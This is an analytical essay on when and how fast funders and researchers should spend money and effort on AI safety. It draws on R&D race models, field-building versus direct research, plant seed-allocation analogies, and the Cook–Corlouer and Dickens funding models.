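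A company can cut spending sharply when it learns that a project will take more work than it had hoped. Suppose the project needs either 10 or 30 units of progress, with even odds, and the company has no rival but the other numbers are the same as in the table. Spending rises from $1.7 million to $3.3 million a year as the company approaches the tenth unit. If the project isn't finished at that point, spending falls at once to $1.5 million a year and then rises to $5 million by the thirtieth unit.

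This gamble is worth $34.1 million at the start, more than the $30.6 million for a project known to need 20 units. Grossman and Shapiro proved that a company always prefers an uncertain project to a certain one with the same average difficulty. The company gets the prize sooner if the project proves easy, and if it proves hard, many of the costs come so late that discounting shrinks them. Adding still more uncertainty can hurt, though, if it means the company learns later that it should have quit.

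They also considered a project made up of separate tasks, where spending more raises the company's chance per year of finishing the current task. The company works at a constant rate within each task but works harder on each new one, even if all the tasks are equally difficult, because it is closer to the prize.

There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, used American defence contractors' reports on thousands of projects to compare planned staffing for the next year with average staffing so far. The ratio of planned to past staffing averaged 1.30, after he dropped values above 4, and its median was also above 1. But contractors' plans exceeded what they later spent by about 14 percent, which explains roughly half of the average ratio's excess over 1.

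The model also predicts a weaker rise where difficulty is less certain, but Lichtenberg found that the ratio was about the same for basic research as for development. The typical completed project was small, lasting 1.4 years and employing about one professional. Discounting has little effect over so short a period, so part of the rise probably has another cause. Lichtenberg suggests that early groundwork may make later progress easier.

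### Why a higher hazard has opposite effects

Both the company and the safety funder choose a spending rate while facing an event that could end the work at any moment. They adjust their schedules in opposite ways because the event affects them differently.

When a rival arrives, the company loses the prize and its accumulated research becomes worthless to it. It also stops paying and keeps its unspent money, so it wishes it had spent less. When transformative AI arrives, the safety funder's accumulated research counts, but in the basic model any leftover money is wasted, so the funder wishes it had spent more.

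In general, the growth rate of spending equals the growth rate of the value of a unit of progress minus the growth rate of the cost of a dollar to the planner, all divided by 1 − η. This rule is also an original derivation. The hazard can reduce either growth rate or both. S(t) is again the probability that the event hasn't happened by date t.

| Planner | Worth of a unit of progress made at date t | Cost of a dollar spent at date t | Growth rate of spending |
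|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a rival | The same at every date before completion | e^(−rt)·S(t) | (r + h)/(1 − η) |
| Safety donor who can use leftover money elsewhere | S(t) | e^(−rt)·S(t) | r/(1 − η) |
| Safety funder with a fund for this purpose only | S(t) | e^(−rt) | (r − h)/(1 − η) |

For the company, the hazard lowers the expected cost of later spending, because the company may never have to pay it. The hazard also lowers the chance of collecting the prize, but equally for early and late work, since all the work earns its return together at completion. For the safety funder, the hazard makes late research less useful, while a dollar set aside for later costs the fund the same whether or not AI arrives first.

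The donor in the middle row pays for safety research from a much larger budget and values leftover money, in today's terms, as highly after arrival as before. The hazard then cancels out, because delaying research reduces the chance that it will be in time and the chance that the donor will have to pay for it by the same proportion. So the case for spending early under short timelines depends partly on what money is worth after arrival. The fixed-fund model treats it as worthless, which favors earlier spending, and a donor who disagrees should spend later than the model recommends.

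### Patent races

A company's rivals also respond to what it does, which makes them players in *Dynamic Game* terms. Kamien and Schwartz treated them as a fixed hazard. Two short models from around 1980 treated them as players by simplifying everything else. Each company picks a single level of spending, which sets its hazard rate of success, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Research doesn't accumulate, so the models have no state variable.

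Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed that a company pays once, at the start. If it pays x for a success hazard of q, and its rivals have a combined hazard of a, its expected profit is

W·q / (a + q + r) − x

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption. Apart from a possible fixed cost at the start, a company pays x per year until somebody wins:

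(W·q − x) / (a + q + r)

This small change reverses the result about effort. Loury found that each company invests less as the number of rivals grows, and Lee and Wilde found that each spends more. With a single payment, more rivals lower the chance that the money will ever bring in the prize, and a company gets none of it back when it loses. With a yearly cost, the bills stop when a rival wins. In that case the best spending rate satisfies

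q′(x)·(W − V) = 1

where q′ is the extra hazard that one more dollar a year buys and V is the value of still being in the race. Success gives the company W but ends a position worth V. Additional rivals make that position less valuable, so the company has more to gain from winning soon.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two results can be. The prize is $100 million, interest is 5 percent, and the success hazard is proportional to the square root of spending. A hazard of 10 percent a year costs $25 million as a single payment or $4 million a year.

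| Companies | Single payment: each pays | Average wait for the first success | Running cost: each spends per year | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.2 million | 14.3 years | $2.1 million | 13.8 years |
| 2 | $11.6 million | 7.3 years | $3.6 million | 5.3 years |
| 5 | $7.0 million | 3.8 years | $5.1 million | 1.8 years |

Under both assumptions, the discovery comes sooner when more companies compete. Loury also found that companies invest more than is best for society, even if the prize reflects the full social value of the invention, because each ignores the loss its success causes the others. That conclusion still holds with Lee and Wilde's change.

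Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let companies vary their spending over time and gave the race a fixed end date, after which the prize is gone. Companies spend more as that date approaches. Grossman and Shapiro point out that the end date alone causes this increase, because the completion rate in such a model is constant and a company with unlimited time would spend evenly.

All these races are memoryless, meaning that past research has no effect on the chance of discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that these are hardly races, since no company can pull ahead. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let past research affect the chance of discovery and found that, under some conditions, the company that is behind works harder to catch up.

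### What safety models can borrow

Hazard rates apply directly to AI safety planning, and so does the assumption that faster work costs more. The models also assume that a developer knows when the project is finished. That is reasonable for a company, which can tell when its invention works, but a safety planner may not know whether the research is sufficient until AI arrives.

Grossman and Shapiro's version with unknown difficulty comes closer. The success function Q(R) can likewise be read as the probability that the problem needs no more than R units of research. For Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, the completion rate is l·Q(R), which never falls. A company with those beliefs would therefore keep raising its spending until it succeeded, because it would take each failure as evidence that success was closer. The safety planner doesn't observe those failures, so it has reason to slow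 down once research is well past the level that gives a 50% chance of success.

The assumption of a private prize doesn't fit safety funders either, because they benefit even when someone else solves the problem first. This largely removes the incentive to race. Reinganum models a similar case in which imitators share the reward. If imitators earn as much as the inventor, each company does less research as more companies join, though none stops entirely, since the others might fail. This model describes published safety research better than a patent race does.

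AI companies do compete for a private prize, however, so the patent-race models remain useful for studying them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on Loury's work and adds a catastrophe hazard that all the companies share.

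## Growing the field or doing the work

Money in a fund earns interest without anyone's help. A research field can grow much faster than a fund, but only if some of its members recruit and train new people instead of doing research. A planner therefore has to divide people's time between growing the field and doing research.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord contrasted direct work, meaning research on a particular risk, with three kinds of work whose benefits come later. Growth is anything that increases the labour available in future, such as raising money or persuading people to join. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill or organisation. Course-setting means finding out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. All three are worth more the earlier they happen, because the benefits last longer. Ord thought an early hour of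 movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Direct work suffers from what he called nearsightedness. Someone who starts decades ahead may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or may struggle with something that later tools would make easy. Money, influence and trained people lose less value this way, because they can move to whatever turns out to matter.

Ord therefore recommended that the field concentrate on growth, self-improvement and course-setting for a decade, then turn to direct work in the following decades. His advice relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years to plan for, and few forecasters would now expect that much time. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or keeps a movement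 from becoming too abstract to hold together.

### Preparing for early or late AI

The same uncertainty about dates can favour direct work. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that comes late, while only those already working can prepare for AI that comes soon. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI within 20 years with one aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away. His first formula gives the ratio of their values:

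v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, and n is how relevant present work will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness. The last term compares the total resources, r, that each problem will have received by the time somebody needs the answer, and the ratio is inverted because returns diminish. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the resources. An extra unit of resources then raises that chance in proportion to 1/r, so it helps most on problems that will receive little other work.

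He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

That formula assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second formula makes the opposite assumption, that each field grows exponentially from whatever work it has already had:

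v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × H(later)/H(soon)

where H is the total work on each problem so far. (He writes it as h, the letter used here for the hazard rate.) The median for the last ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work on the later scenario is now worth about half as much again as work on the early one.

A different assumption about growth reverses the answer. If a field grows from its own past work, raising that work by 1 percent today leaves the total 1 percent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AI comes in ten years or in fifty. The early scenario therefore loses the factor-of-ten advantage it had in the first formula from having had less time to attract work. Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions were extreme and the truth lay between them.

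The individual estimates varied so much that the medians deserve little trust. The first formula gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest numbers and 153 with everyone's highest. The probabilities are also out of date. "Soon" meant before about 2035. With the other medians unchanged, the second formula also favours the early scenario if that scenario is more than a third as likely as the later one, and even Ord's broad 2026 distribution puts it well above that threshold.

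### When to stop recruiting

Neither formula gives a date for moving people from recruitment to research. The control model that follows does, and both it and its numerical examples are original. The state variable is L, the number of people in the field. The control is a, the share of them who do direct work, while the rest recruit and train:

dL/dt = g·(1 − a)·L

dR/dt = a·L

J = ∫ p(t)·R(t) dt

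If everyone recruits, the field grows at rate g. As in the fixed-fund model, the goal is to maximize the expected amount of research done by the time AI arrives. By the same integration by parts, this amount equals R(0) + ∫ S(t)·a·L dt.

Suppose one person recruits for a short time dt instead of doing research. The field loses dt of research and gains g·dt people, each of whom can then do research until AI arrives. On average that will take

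m(t) = ∫ S(s) ds / S(t), with s running from t to infinity

which is the expected remaining time, given that AI has not arrived by t. Recruiting is the better choice when g·m(t) is greater than 1. If m(t) only ever falls, the whole field should recruit until

m(t) = 1/g

and then do nothing but research. At 25 percent growth, the switch comes when the expected remaining time falls to four years. It happens all at once because returns to direct work don't diminish in this version, so whatever is best for one person is best for everyone.

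If AI will arrive in exactly twelve years, a field of 100 people growing at 25 percent gets the most research done by recruiting for eight years, reaching 739 people, and then doing research for four. That produces 2,956 person-years of research, compared with 1,200 if the original 100 start at once. Switching to research two years too early produces 9 percent less than the best plan, and switching two years too late produces 18 percent less. If recruits need a year of training before they are useful, the field should stop recruiting five years before the deadline instead of four.

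Under a constant hazard h, the expected remaining time is always 1/h, so the better choice between recruiting and research never changes. If h is above the field's growth rate g, everyone should do research from the first day. If h is below g, recruiting beats research by the same amount every year, so the field recruits forever and does no research. At 25 percent growth, the two are equally good when the median time to the deadline is 2.8 years, and a shorter median favours research. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast has a hazard of 38 to 92 percent a year, which implies an expected wait of 13 to 32 months. That favours research now, unless the field can grow by at least 38 percent a year.

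If the hazard rises, the field should eventually switch from recruiting to research, but the switch can come very late. In the fixed-fund example, the hazard rises from zero by two percentage points a year, which puts the median arrival 8.3 years away. With that hazard and 25 percent growth, the field should recruit for 9.2 years. There is a 57 percent chance that AI arrives before then, when no new research has been done. The plan still produces the most research on average, because the field does so much in the remaining 43 percent of cases. Few planners would accept that gamble, which suggests that maximizing expected research is the wrong goal when the field can grow this fast.

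Log-normal forecasts make the rule harder to apply. Their long tails keep the expected wait far above the median, and the hazard eventually starts to fall, after which each year without AI lengthens the expected wait. For the log-normal through the 25 and 50 percent points of the 2022 Metaculus forecast, the expected remaining time never drops below 36 years. For a much shorter forecast, 25 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2030, it never drops below 7.4 years. Under the rule, a field growing at 25 percent would therefore recruit forever with either forecast.

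With slower growth of 12 percent, the threshold is 8.3 years. Under the shorter forecast, the expected wait falls below that threshold in about the second year and rises back above it in about the fifteenth, so a field that has moved to research would have reason to start recruiting again. The prospect of a second recruitment drive also makes people more valuable beforehand, so the simple rule is no longer exact. A log-normal forecast ultimately leaves no best schedule, as in the fixed-fund model.

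A limit on the field's size would fix this. Ord expects growth to level off once the movement has reached the people most likely to join, which would leave only the research to do.

### Attrition and crowding

If the field loses a fraction δ of its members each year, recruits contribute until they quit or AI arrives. The field should switch from recruiting to research when the expected length of that contribution falls to 1/g. With gross recruitment of 25 percent a year and attrition of 10 percent, the switch comes 5.1 years before a known arrival date. In the twelve-year example, the field grows from 100 people to 281 before the switch, then shrinks to 169 by the end because nobody replaces those who leave. Direct work is therefore zero for nearly seven years, jumps to its peak and then declines.

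The parallelization penalty makes the front less steep. If research progresses at (a·L)^η instead of a·L, the first few researchers achieve a great deal, and it pays to have some from the beginning. Without attrition, direct work then grows at

(g − h) / (1 − η)

until everyone is doing it. This is the fixed-fund formula with the growth of the field in place of interest. As long as the hazard never falls, the last recruiters still change over when the expected remaining time reaches 1/g. People differ from money in that research doesn't use them up, so the field can keep everyone at work until the deadline.

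With η at 0.5 and a known deadline twelve years away, seven of the original 100 people start research immediately. Their number grows at 50 percent a year, and from year eight the whole field, by then 396 people, is doing research. This schedule also avoids a practical problem with pure recruitment, which is that newcomers would have no research to learn from.

### Annual plants and their seeds

Biologists studied the same problem in plants that live for one season. A plant can use the products of photosynthesis to grow more leaves, which increases later production, or to make seeds, which are all that survives the winter. Cohen (1971) showed in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time* that when the season has a fixed length, the plant produces the most seed by putting everything into growth at first and then switching completely to seed. If it can't reuse its leaves to make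 seed, the switch comes 1/k before the end of the season, where k is its growth rate. The same rule applies to a field with a known deadline, which does best by growing first and then switching completely to doing the work.

Cohen also considered seasons of random length and found that the best transition becomes more gradual as the length varies more. Amir and Cohen (1990) later showed, in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, that the best transition also depends on what the plant maximises. A gradual transition is best for a plant that maximises the expected logarithm of its seed yield, whereas one that maximises the expected yield itself should still switch abruptly, even when conditions vary at random. Biologists often prefer the logarithm because a family line multiplies from year to year, and one year without seeds can end it. A gradual transition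 produces less seed on average, but the yield varies less and the risk of extinction is lower.

King and Roughgarden worked out the logarithmic case in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants* (1982). *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (2022) extends their analysis to a family of goals. Mixed growth appears under any goal in that family that gives less credit for each additional seed. A linear goal is on the boundary of what the paper calls "gambler's" strategies, and under it the plant still switches abruptly from vegetative to reproductive growth.

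The paper also provides a check on the 1/g rule. If the season is equally likely to end at any moment up to some last possible date, a plant with a linear goal switches 2/k before that date. The expected remaining time at the switch is half of 2/k, or 1/k.

With the logarithmic goal, the plant stops growing its body earlier, about 2.8/k before the last possible date. Before that, it divides its production between growth and seed, and the share going to seed climbs to 56 percent before jumping to 100 percent when growth stops. A plant that already has plenty of seed begins by growing, but one with very little makes seed straight away, in case the season is about to end, and only later returns to growth. A safety field with a similar goal and little research behind it would also start with direct work, contrary to the advice to build first and research later.

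Bee and wasp colonies that last one summer face the same choice between raising workers and raising the males and queens that found the next generation. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, measured success by the geometric mean across years, which amounts to the logarithmic goal. Their results resemble the attrition case, because workers multiply until the switch and then die off without replacement. When the length of the season varied moderately, the best switch came earlier but was still abrupt. It became gradual only when the variation was extreme. They concluded that unpredictable seasons probably don't explain the gradual transitions that biologists see in some real colonies.

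The plant model supports the same conclusion, since mixed growth requires the range of possible end dates to be wider than 2.8/k, or about eleven years for a field growing at 25 percent a year. For bees, the length of summer varies by far less than the equivalent threshold, but Ord's 80 percent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. A planner with a broad forecast and a cautious goal therefore has good reason to recruit and do research at the same time.

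The usual goal makes a planner cautious only when the amount of research is above R₀, the level at which the odds of success are even, because only there does the S-shaped success function give each unit of research less credit than the last. Below R₀, each unit adds more than the last, so the planner favors risk, as the gambler does.

### Capacity that grows and work that goes stale

Cook and Corlouer built a second model around a similar choice, separate from their main one, which divides money between research and influence. Its first state variable is capacity, K, a stock of things that grow: people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. Its second is direct work, C, which goes stale. Their examples are putting safety ideas into current AI systems and calling in favours from developers or policymakers. Leaving out an optional warning period before arrival, the model is

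dK/dt = r(t)·K − x

dC/dt = c(t)·x^η − λ·C

U = ∫ p(t)·Q(C(t))·e^(−dt) dt

The control x is the rate at which the planner spends capacity. Q is the usual S-shaped curve, and c(t) allows the capacity needed for direct work to rise, up to double the original amount, as other groups compete for influence. Capacity grows at 40 percent a year at first, slowing to 20 percent. The decay rate λ is 0.5, so 61 percent of a piece of work is still useful after one year and 37 percent after two. These inputs are guesses, as in the main model, and η is again 0.3.

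In this model, using capacity consumes it, whereas in the model of field size, researchers remain available after a day's work. A favour from a policymaker does seem to get used up, but a skilled engineer can keep working unless the work burns them out.

With median arrival dates of 2040 and 2050, the best schedules spend very little at first, no more than about 3 percent of capacity a year. With a median of 2030, they spend between 5 and 10 percent. In every case that Cook and Corlouer ran, the heaviest spending begins after the most likely arrival date. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that they suggested it might be a reductio ad absurdum of the model.

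### Why the peak can come so late

Part of the answer is that the most likely date in a log-normal forecast is much earlier than the median. The forecasts that Cook and Corlouer used for this model have medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, but log-normal curves fitted to them, counting from 2022, have their most likely dates in about 2024, 2027 and 2033. Spending most heavily after 2027 is therefore unsurprising for someone who gives AI an even chance of arriving after 2040.

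The rest of the answer follows from a simplified version of the model, which is again an original derivation. Let capacity grow at a constant rate g, and let each unit of work add equally to success. For perfectly perishable work, which helps only if AI arrives at that moment, the planner maximises ∫ p(t)·x^η dt. By the same argument as for the fixed fund, spending grows at

(g + p′/p) / (1 − η)

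where p′/p is the growth rate of the arrival density. Spending peaks where the density is falling as fast as capacity is growing. At the most likely date, the density is level, so waiting a little longer costs almost nothing in probability while capacity is still growing at its full rate. As long as capacity grows at all, the peak has to come later. Cook and Corlouer explain their result in much the same way, and their discount rate adds to the speed at which the density falls.

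Spending on durable work follows the fixed-fund rule, with the growth rate g replacing the interest rate, so it peaks when the hazard rate equals g. The peak can come before or after the most likely deadline.

The table uses the rising hazard from the recruitment example, for which the most likely arrival time is year 7.1 and the median is year 8.3.

| Growth of capacity per year | Peak for durable work | Peak for perishable work |
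|---|---|---|
| 5% | Year 2.5 | Year 8.4 |
| 10% | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| 20% | Year 10 | Year 13.7 |

Work that decays at 50 percent a year falls between the two columns. At 20 percent growth, it peaks a little after year 12.

The commenter's unease is most understandable in the bottom row, where AI has an 85 percent chance of arriving before perishable work peaks. Even so, with η at 0.3, spending on perishable work at the most likely arrival date is already 42 percent of its maximum. The peak is higher because a planner who gets that far has much more capacity to spend. The assumption to doubt, if any, is that a field can keep growing at 20 percent for over a decade. With 5 percent growth, perishable work peaks just over a year after the most likely arrival date.

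The simplified rule doesn't fully explain Cook and Corlouer's schedules. Even under their shortest forecast, the arrival density never falls faster than 14 percent a year, or 16 percent with their discount rate included, while capacity always grows by at least 20 percent a year. If the goal had no ceiling, spending would rise forever. The peaks in their results must come mostly from the success function, in which more direct work adds little once enough is in place.

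If the hazard is rising, durable work should peak before perishable work, as in the table. A planner would start with theory and reusable tools, and leave fixes for particular AI systems and appeals to policymakers until later. If the hazard is falling, the order reverses, because the arrival density drops faster than the survival probability.

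## The Cook and Corlouer model of spending on AI safety

The three-line system simplifies a much larger model. In the full model, the funder can buy both research and influence over AI developers, which lose value over time. The user supplies about 40 inputs. Cook and Corlouer concluded in 2022 that funders were spending too slowly, at no more than 3 percent of their capital a year, when the best rate was at least 5 percent and in some cases 35 percent. A simpler model from 2021 gives much lower rates, mainly because it uses a different objective.

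### Dickens's decade-by-decade model

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, tests the intuition that short timelines call for fast spending. He treats all AI safety donors as a single donor who decides once a decade, for two centuries, how much capital to spend on research and how much to invest. (His optimisation program couldn't handle yearly decisions.) The donor doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe, and both quantities follow log-normal distributions. If the donor has funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, the payoff is the logarithm of the remaining capital. Otherwise, everyone dies and the payoff is zero.

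In the notation of the earlier models, the donors maximise

U = Σ pₙ·Q(Rₙ)·ln(Mₙ)

where pₙ is the probability that AGI arrives in decade n, and Q(R) is the probability that the problem needs no more than R of research spending.

| Median arrival | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% of capital a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | A peak of 3% a year near the median date |
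| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The spending rates are low because every dollar spent on research reduces the payoff in the worlds that survive. An earlier version of the model gave leftover money no value and only minimised the chance of extinction, so its schedules used much more of the budget each decade. When timelines were short and investment returns low, the donors spent a little per decade and then everything they had left, usually in the decade of greatest risk or shortly before it. Neither version penalises fast spending, since money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which amounts to setting η at 1. In the earlier version, the only reason to wait was the return on investments.

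Dickens changed the goal because he thought the answer was trivial if the money had no other use. William Kiely objected in the comments that a good outcome would be worth an astronomical amount, so leftover capital should matter very little compared with the chance of achieving that outcome. Dickens replied that he had no settled view of the world after AGI, and that finding the same link between timelines and spending under the new goal made the result stronger. This reasonably defends the link, but not the percentages, which depend even on the unit of money because the payoff is logarithmic. Spending 30 percent of a $10 billion fund lowers the payoff from survival by 1.5 percent if money is measured in dollars and by 15 percent if it is measured in billions, while extinction scores zero either way.

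### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer return to the goal that Kiely preferred, the probability that AGI goes well. A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and chooses two spending rates, x_R for research and x_I for influence. The research stock R includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models that the funder's side can deploy. The influence stock I measures how much control the funder has over AI development, whether through personal connections or through policy. The three stocks change as follows:

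dM/dt = r(t)·M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R)·R^(α_R) + λ_R·R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I)·I^(α_I)·c(t) + λ_I·I

A stock becomes cheaper to add to as it grows if its exponent, α_R or α_I, is above zero, and more expensive if the exponent is below zero. The λ terms are the rates at which the stocks grow or shrink by themselves, and c(t) is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. The appendix prints the last term of the influence equation with a minus sign, but because λ_I is negative, this would make influence grow without any spending.

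| Input | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fund | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of money in 2022 | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Growth of money in the long run | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Discount rate, d | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |
| Returns exponent for research, η_R | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns exponent for influence, η_I | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research, α_R | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
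| Effect of existing influence, α_I | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Change in research without spending, λ_R | −0.03 a year | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| Change in influence without spending, λ_I | −0.25 a year | −3 to −0.15 |
| Influence per dollar in the long run, relative to 2015 | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

Money grows quickly at first because the funder can recruit new donors as well as invest. The growth rate then falls most of the way to the stock market's historical return within ten years. The exponent for influence is lower than the one for research because ways of gaining influence vary so much in price. One person building a community costs about $100,000 a year, while buying a stake in an AI company to sway its decisions costs about $100 million. Existing influence makes further influence cheaper, because a good reputation creates opportunities. But influence has a half-life of only 2.8 years, because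 the companies a funder knows may lose their lead. Competition also makes influence more expensive over time. A dollar bought 90 percent as much influence in 2017 as in 2015 and 60 percent as much in 2022, and would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

The model assumes that research decays at 3 percent a year, a half-life of 23 years, which looks optimistic. Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. They spread this loss over 38 years to get a yearly rate, but 2022 to 2050 is only 28 years. Over 28 years, the decay rate is between 4 and 16 percent a year, which is above their 3 percent. The lower rate is reasonable only if a good part of the research stock isn't about language models.

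### From preparedness to a chance of success

Research and influence combine into one number, the funder's preparedness, written Z here because S already stands for the survival probability:

Z = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ on research is 0.6. The exponent ρ determines how well one stock can replace the other. At 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very negative values preparedness depends almost entirely on the scarcer one. Cook and Corlouer choose 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but solving it in practice requires some influence over developers. With 10 units of each, preparedness is 10. With 15 of research and 5 of influence it is still about 10, but with 20 of research and no influence it drops to 3.6.

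Preparedness then takes the place of research in the S-shaped success function:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(Z − Z₀)))

where Z₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and l is the steepness of the curve. The appendix leaves out the reciprocal and prints only 1 + e^(−l·(Z − Z₀)), which is always above 1 and falls as preparedness rises. The funder maximises

U = ∫ p(t)·Q(Z(t))·e^(−d·t) dt

At a discount rate of 2 percent, success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as success in 2022.

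With two kinds of spending, Pontryagin's condition becomes

η_R·x_R^(η_R−1)·R^(α_R)·v_R = η_I·x_I^(η_I−1)·I^(α_I)·c·v_I = v_M

With the minus sign that the appendix leaves out, the shadow values of money and research change as follows:

dv_M/dt = −r·v_M

dv_R/dt = −p·e^(−d·t)·Q′(Z)·∂Z/∂R − (λ_R + α_R·x_R^(η_R)·R^(α_R−1))·v_R

The equation for influence has the same form as the one for research, with c(t) multiplying the spending term. The fund must also be empty at the end of the planning period.

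### Results for nine cases

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three forecasts of AGI's arrival, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25 percent chance of going well, and the steepness l is 0.2. The figures are 10 percent and 0.1 for the medium case, and 4 percent and 0.05 for the hard one. The appendix gives 0.15 as the best guess for the steepness, which matches none of the three cases. The formula for Q implies that the funder needs 5.5 more units of preparedness to reach a 50 percent chance in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard one.

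The table gives the average share of the fund spent each year from 2022 to 2030. It also gives the improvement in U over a funder who always spends 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence.

| Difficulty | Spending, median 2030 | Spending, median 2040 | Spending, median 2050 | Gain, 2030 | Gain, 2040 | Gain, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% | 37.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
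| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% | 39.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% or 6% | 6.5%, 5% or 9% | 12.3% | 5.85% | 1.55% |

Where a cell has several figures, Cook and Corlouer give different numbers in different places. They also describe the gain in the medium case with a 2040 median as "around 30%", twice the figure in their table. The gain is smaller, generally 5 to 15 percent, when they compare the best schedule with spending only what the fund earns.

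These gains are relative. In their tests of individual inputs, U is about 0.32 with the standard fund, and at that level a 15 percent gain is roughly four percentage points.

Spending is split about equally between research and influence this decade. Spending on influence then falls faster, because influence becomes so expensive. The amount of influence a dollar buys falls from 60 percent of its 2015 level to 2 percent. With η_I at 0.2, that change alone would cut optimal spending on influence about 70-fold.

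The overall spending rates are well above those of the fixed-fund formula, which gives about 2 percent a year for an 18-year median, or 4.7 percent with the same discount rate. They are higher even though money grows faster here in the early years, which should favour waiting. The extra early spending probably comes from the rising price of influence and from the limit on Q, which removes the benefit of having an enormous stock of research late on.

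### Why a small fund may save while a large one spends

In this model, unlike the fixed-fund model, the best share to spend depends on how much money there is. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with ten times the standard $4 billion should spend a much larger share at first than a funder with a tenth of the standard amount.

Because the curve is S-shaped, the best time to spend depends on how much money the funder has. Suppose nothing helps until a programme costing $8 billion is complete. A funder with $10 billion should pay for it now and be ready whenever advanced AI arrives. A funder with $4 billion can't afford it, so it does best to invest until its money has doubled, even though things will go badly if AI arrives before then. The model's curve is smoother, but the first dollars spent still achieve little, so the effect is similar.

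A harder problem raises spending under short timelines and lowers it under long ones. With a 2030 median, spending rises from 25 to 35 percent a year, and with a 2040 median it falls from 18 percent to 6 or 8. This is probably because the funder has no time to let the money grow under the short timeline, but can save for a serious attempt later under the long one.

### Serial and parallel research

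Early spending is higher when α_R is 0.5 or −0.5 than when it is zero. At 0.5, each advance makes the next one cheaper, for example by splitting a problem into parts that more people can work on. Cook and Corlouer call this highly parallelizable research. At −0.5, research is what they call highly serial, and the field gets stuck on a few problems that few people can solve. They were surprised that early spending is also higher in the serial case and left the question for later work.

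Some algebra, which is original to this account, narrows down the explanation. If we ignore decay and start from no research, the research equation can be solved to give

R^(1−α_R) / (1 − α_R) = ∫ x_R^(η_R) dt

The right side is the total effort so far, after the parallelization penalty. The final stock depends only on that total, not on the order in which the funder did the work. So α_R changes how much preparedness a given total produces, but it doesn't penalise haste, even when research is "highly serial". The penalty for haste comes from η_R.

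With spending in millions of dollars and the standard inputs, the research stock in 2022 is about 26 units, so raising α_R to 0.5 makes the next dollar of research several times as productive, and lowering it to −0.5 makes it several times less productive. In the parallel case, the funder is effectively much richer, and richer funders spend faster. In the serial case, research returns little per dollar, so the funder may turn to influence, which is cheapest now. This second explanation is a guess, and testing it would require running the model with influence switched off.

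### Betting on long or short timelines

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save money for the worlds in which it comes late. The reason to save would be that little can be done if AGI comes early, but this justifies saving only if the chance of success is very low now and rises steeply at a level of preparedness that the funder can reach within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little. Their example combines a median AGI arrival date of 2030 with a 0.1 percent chance of success today, a 0.5 percent discount rate and a ρ of 0.8.

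The opposite bet is to spend fast now even though AGI is probably decades away. This makes sense when research can't replace influence and influence either wears out quickly or soon becomes expensive. A funder can't stockpile such influence for a late arrival and may not be able to afford it by then, so it can do the most if AGI arrives early. Cook and Corlouer recommend studying this bet further because the opportunity won't last. But the case for it depends heavily on their guess about the future price of influence, and their interval for that price spans a factor of 100.

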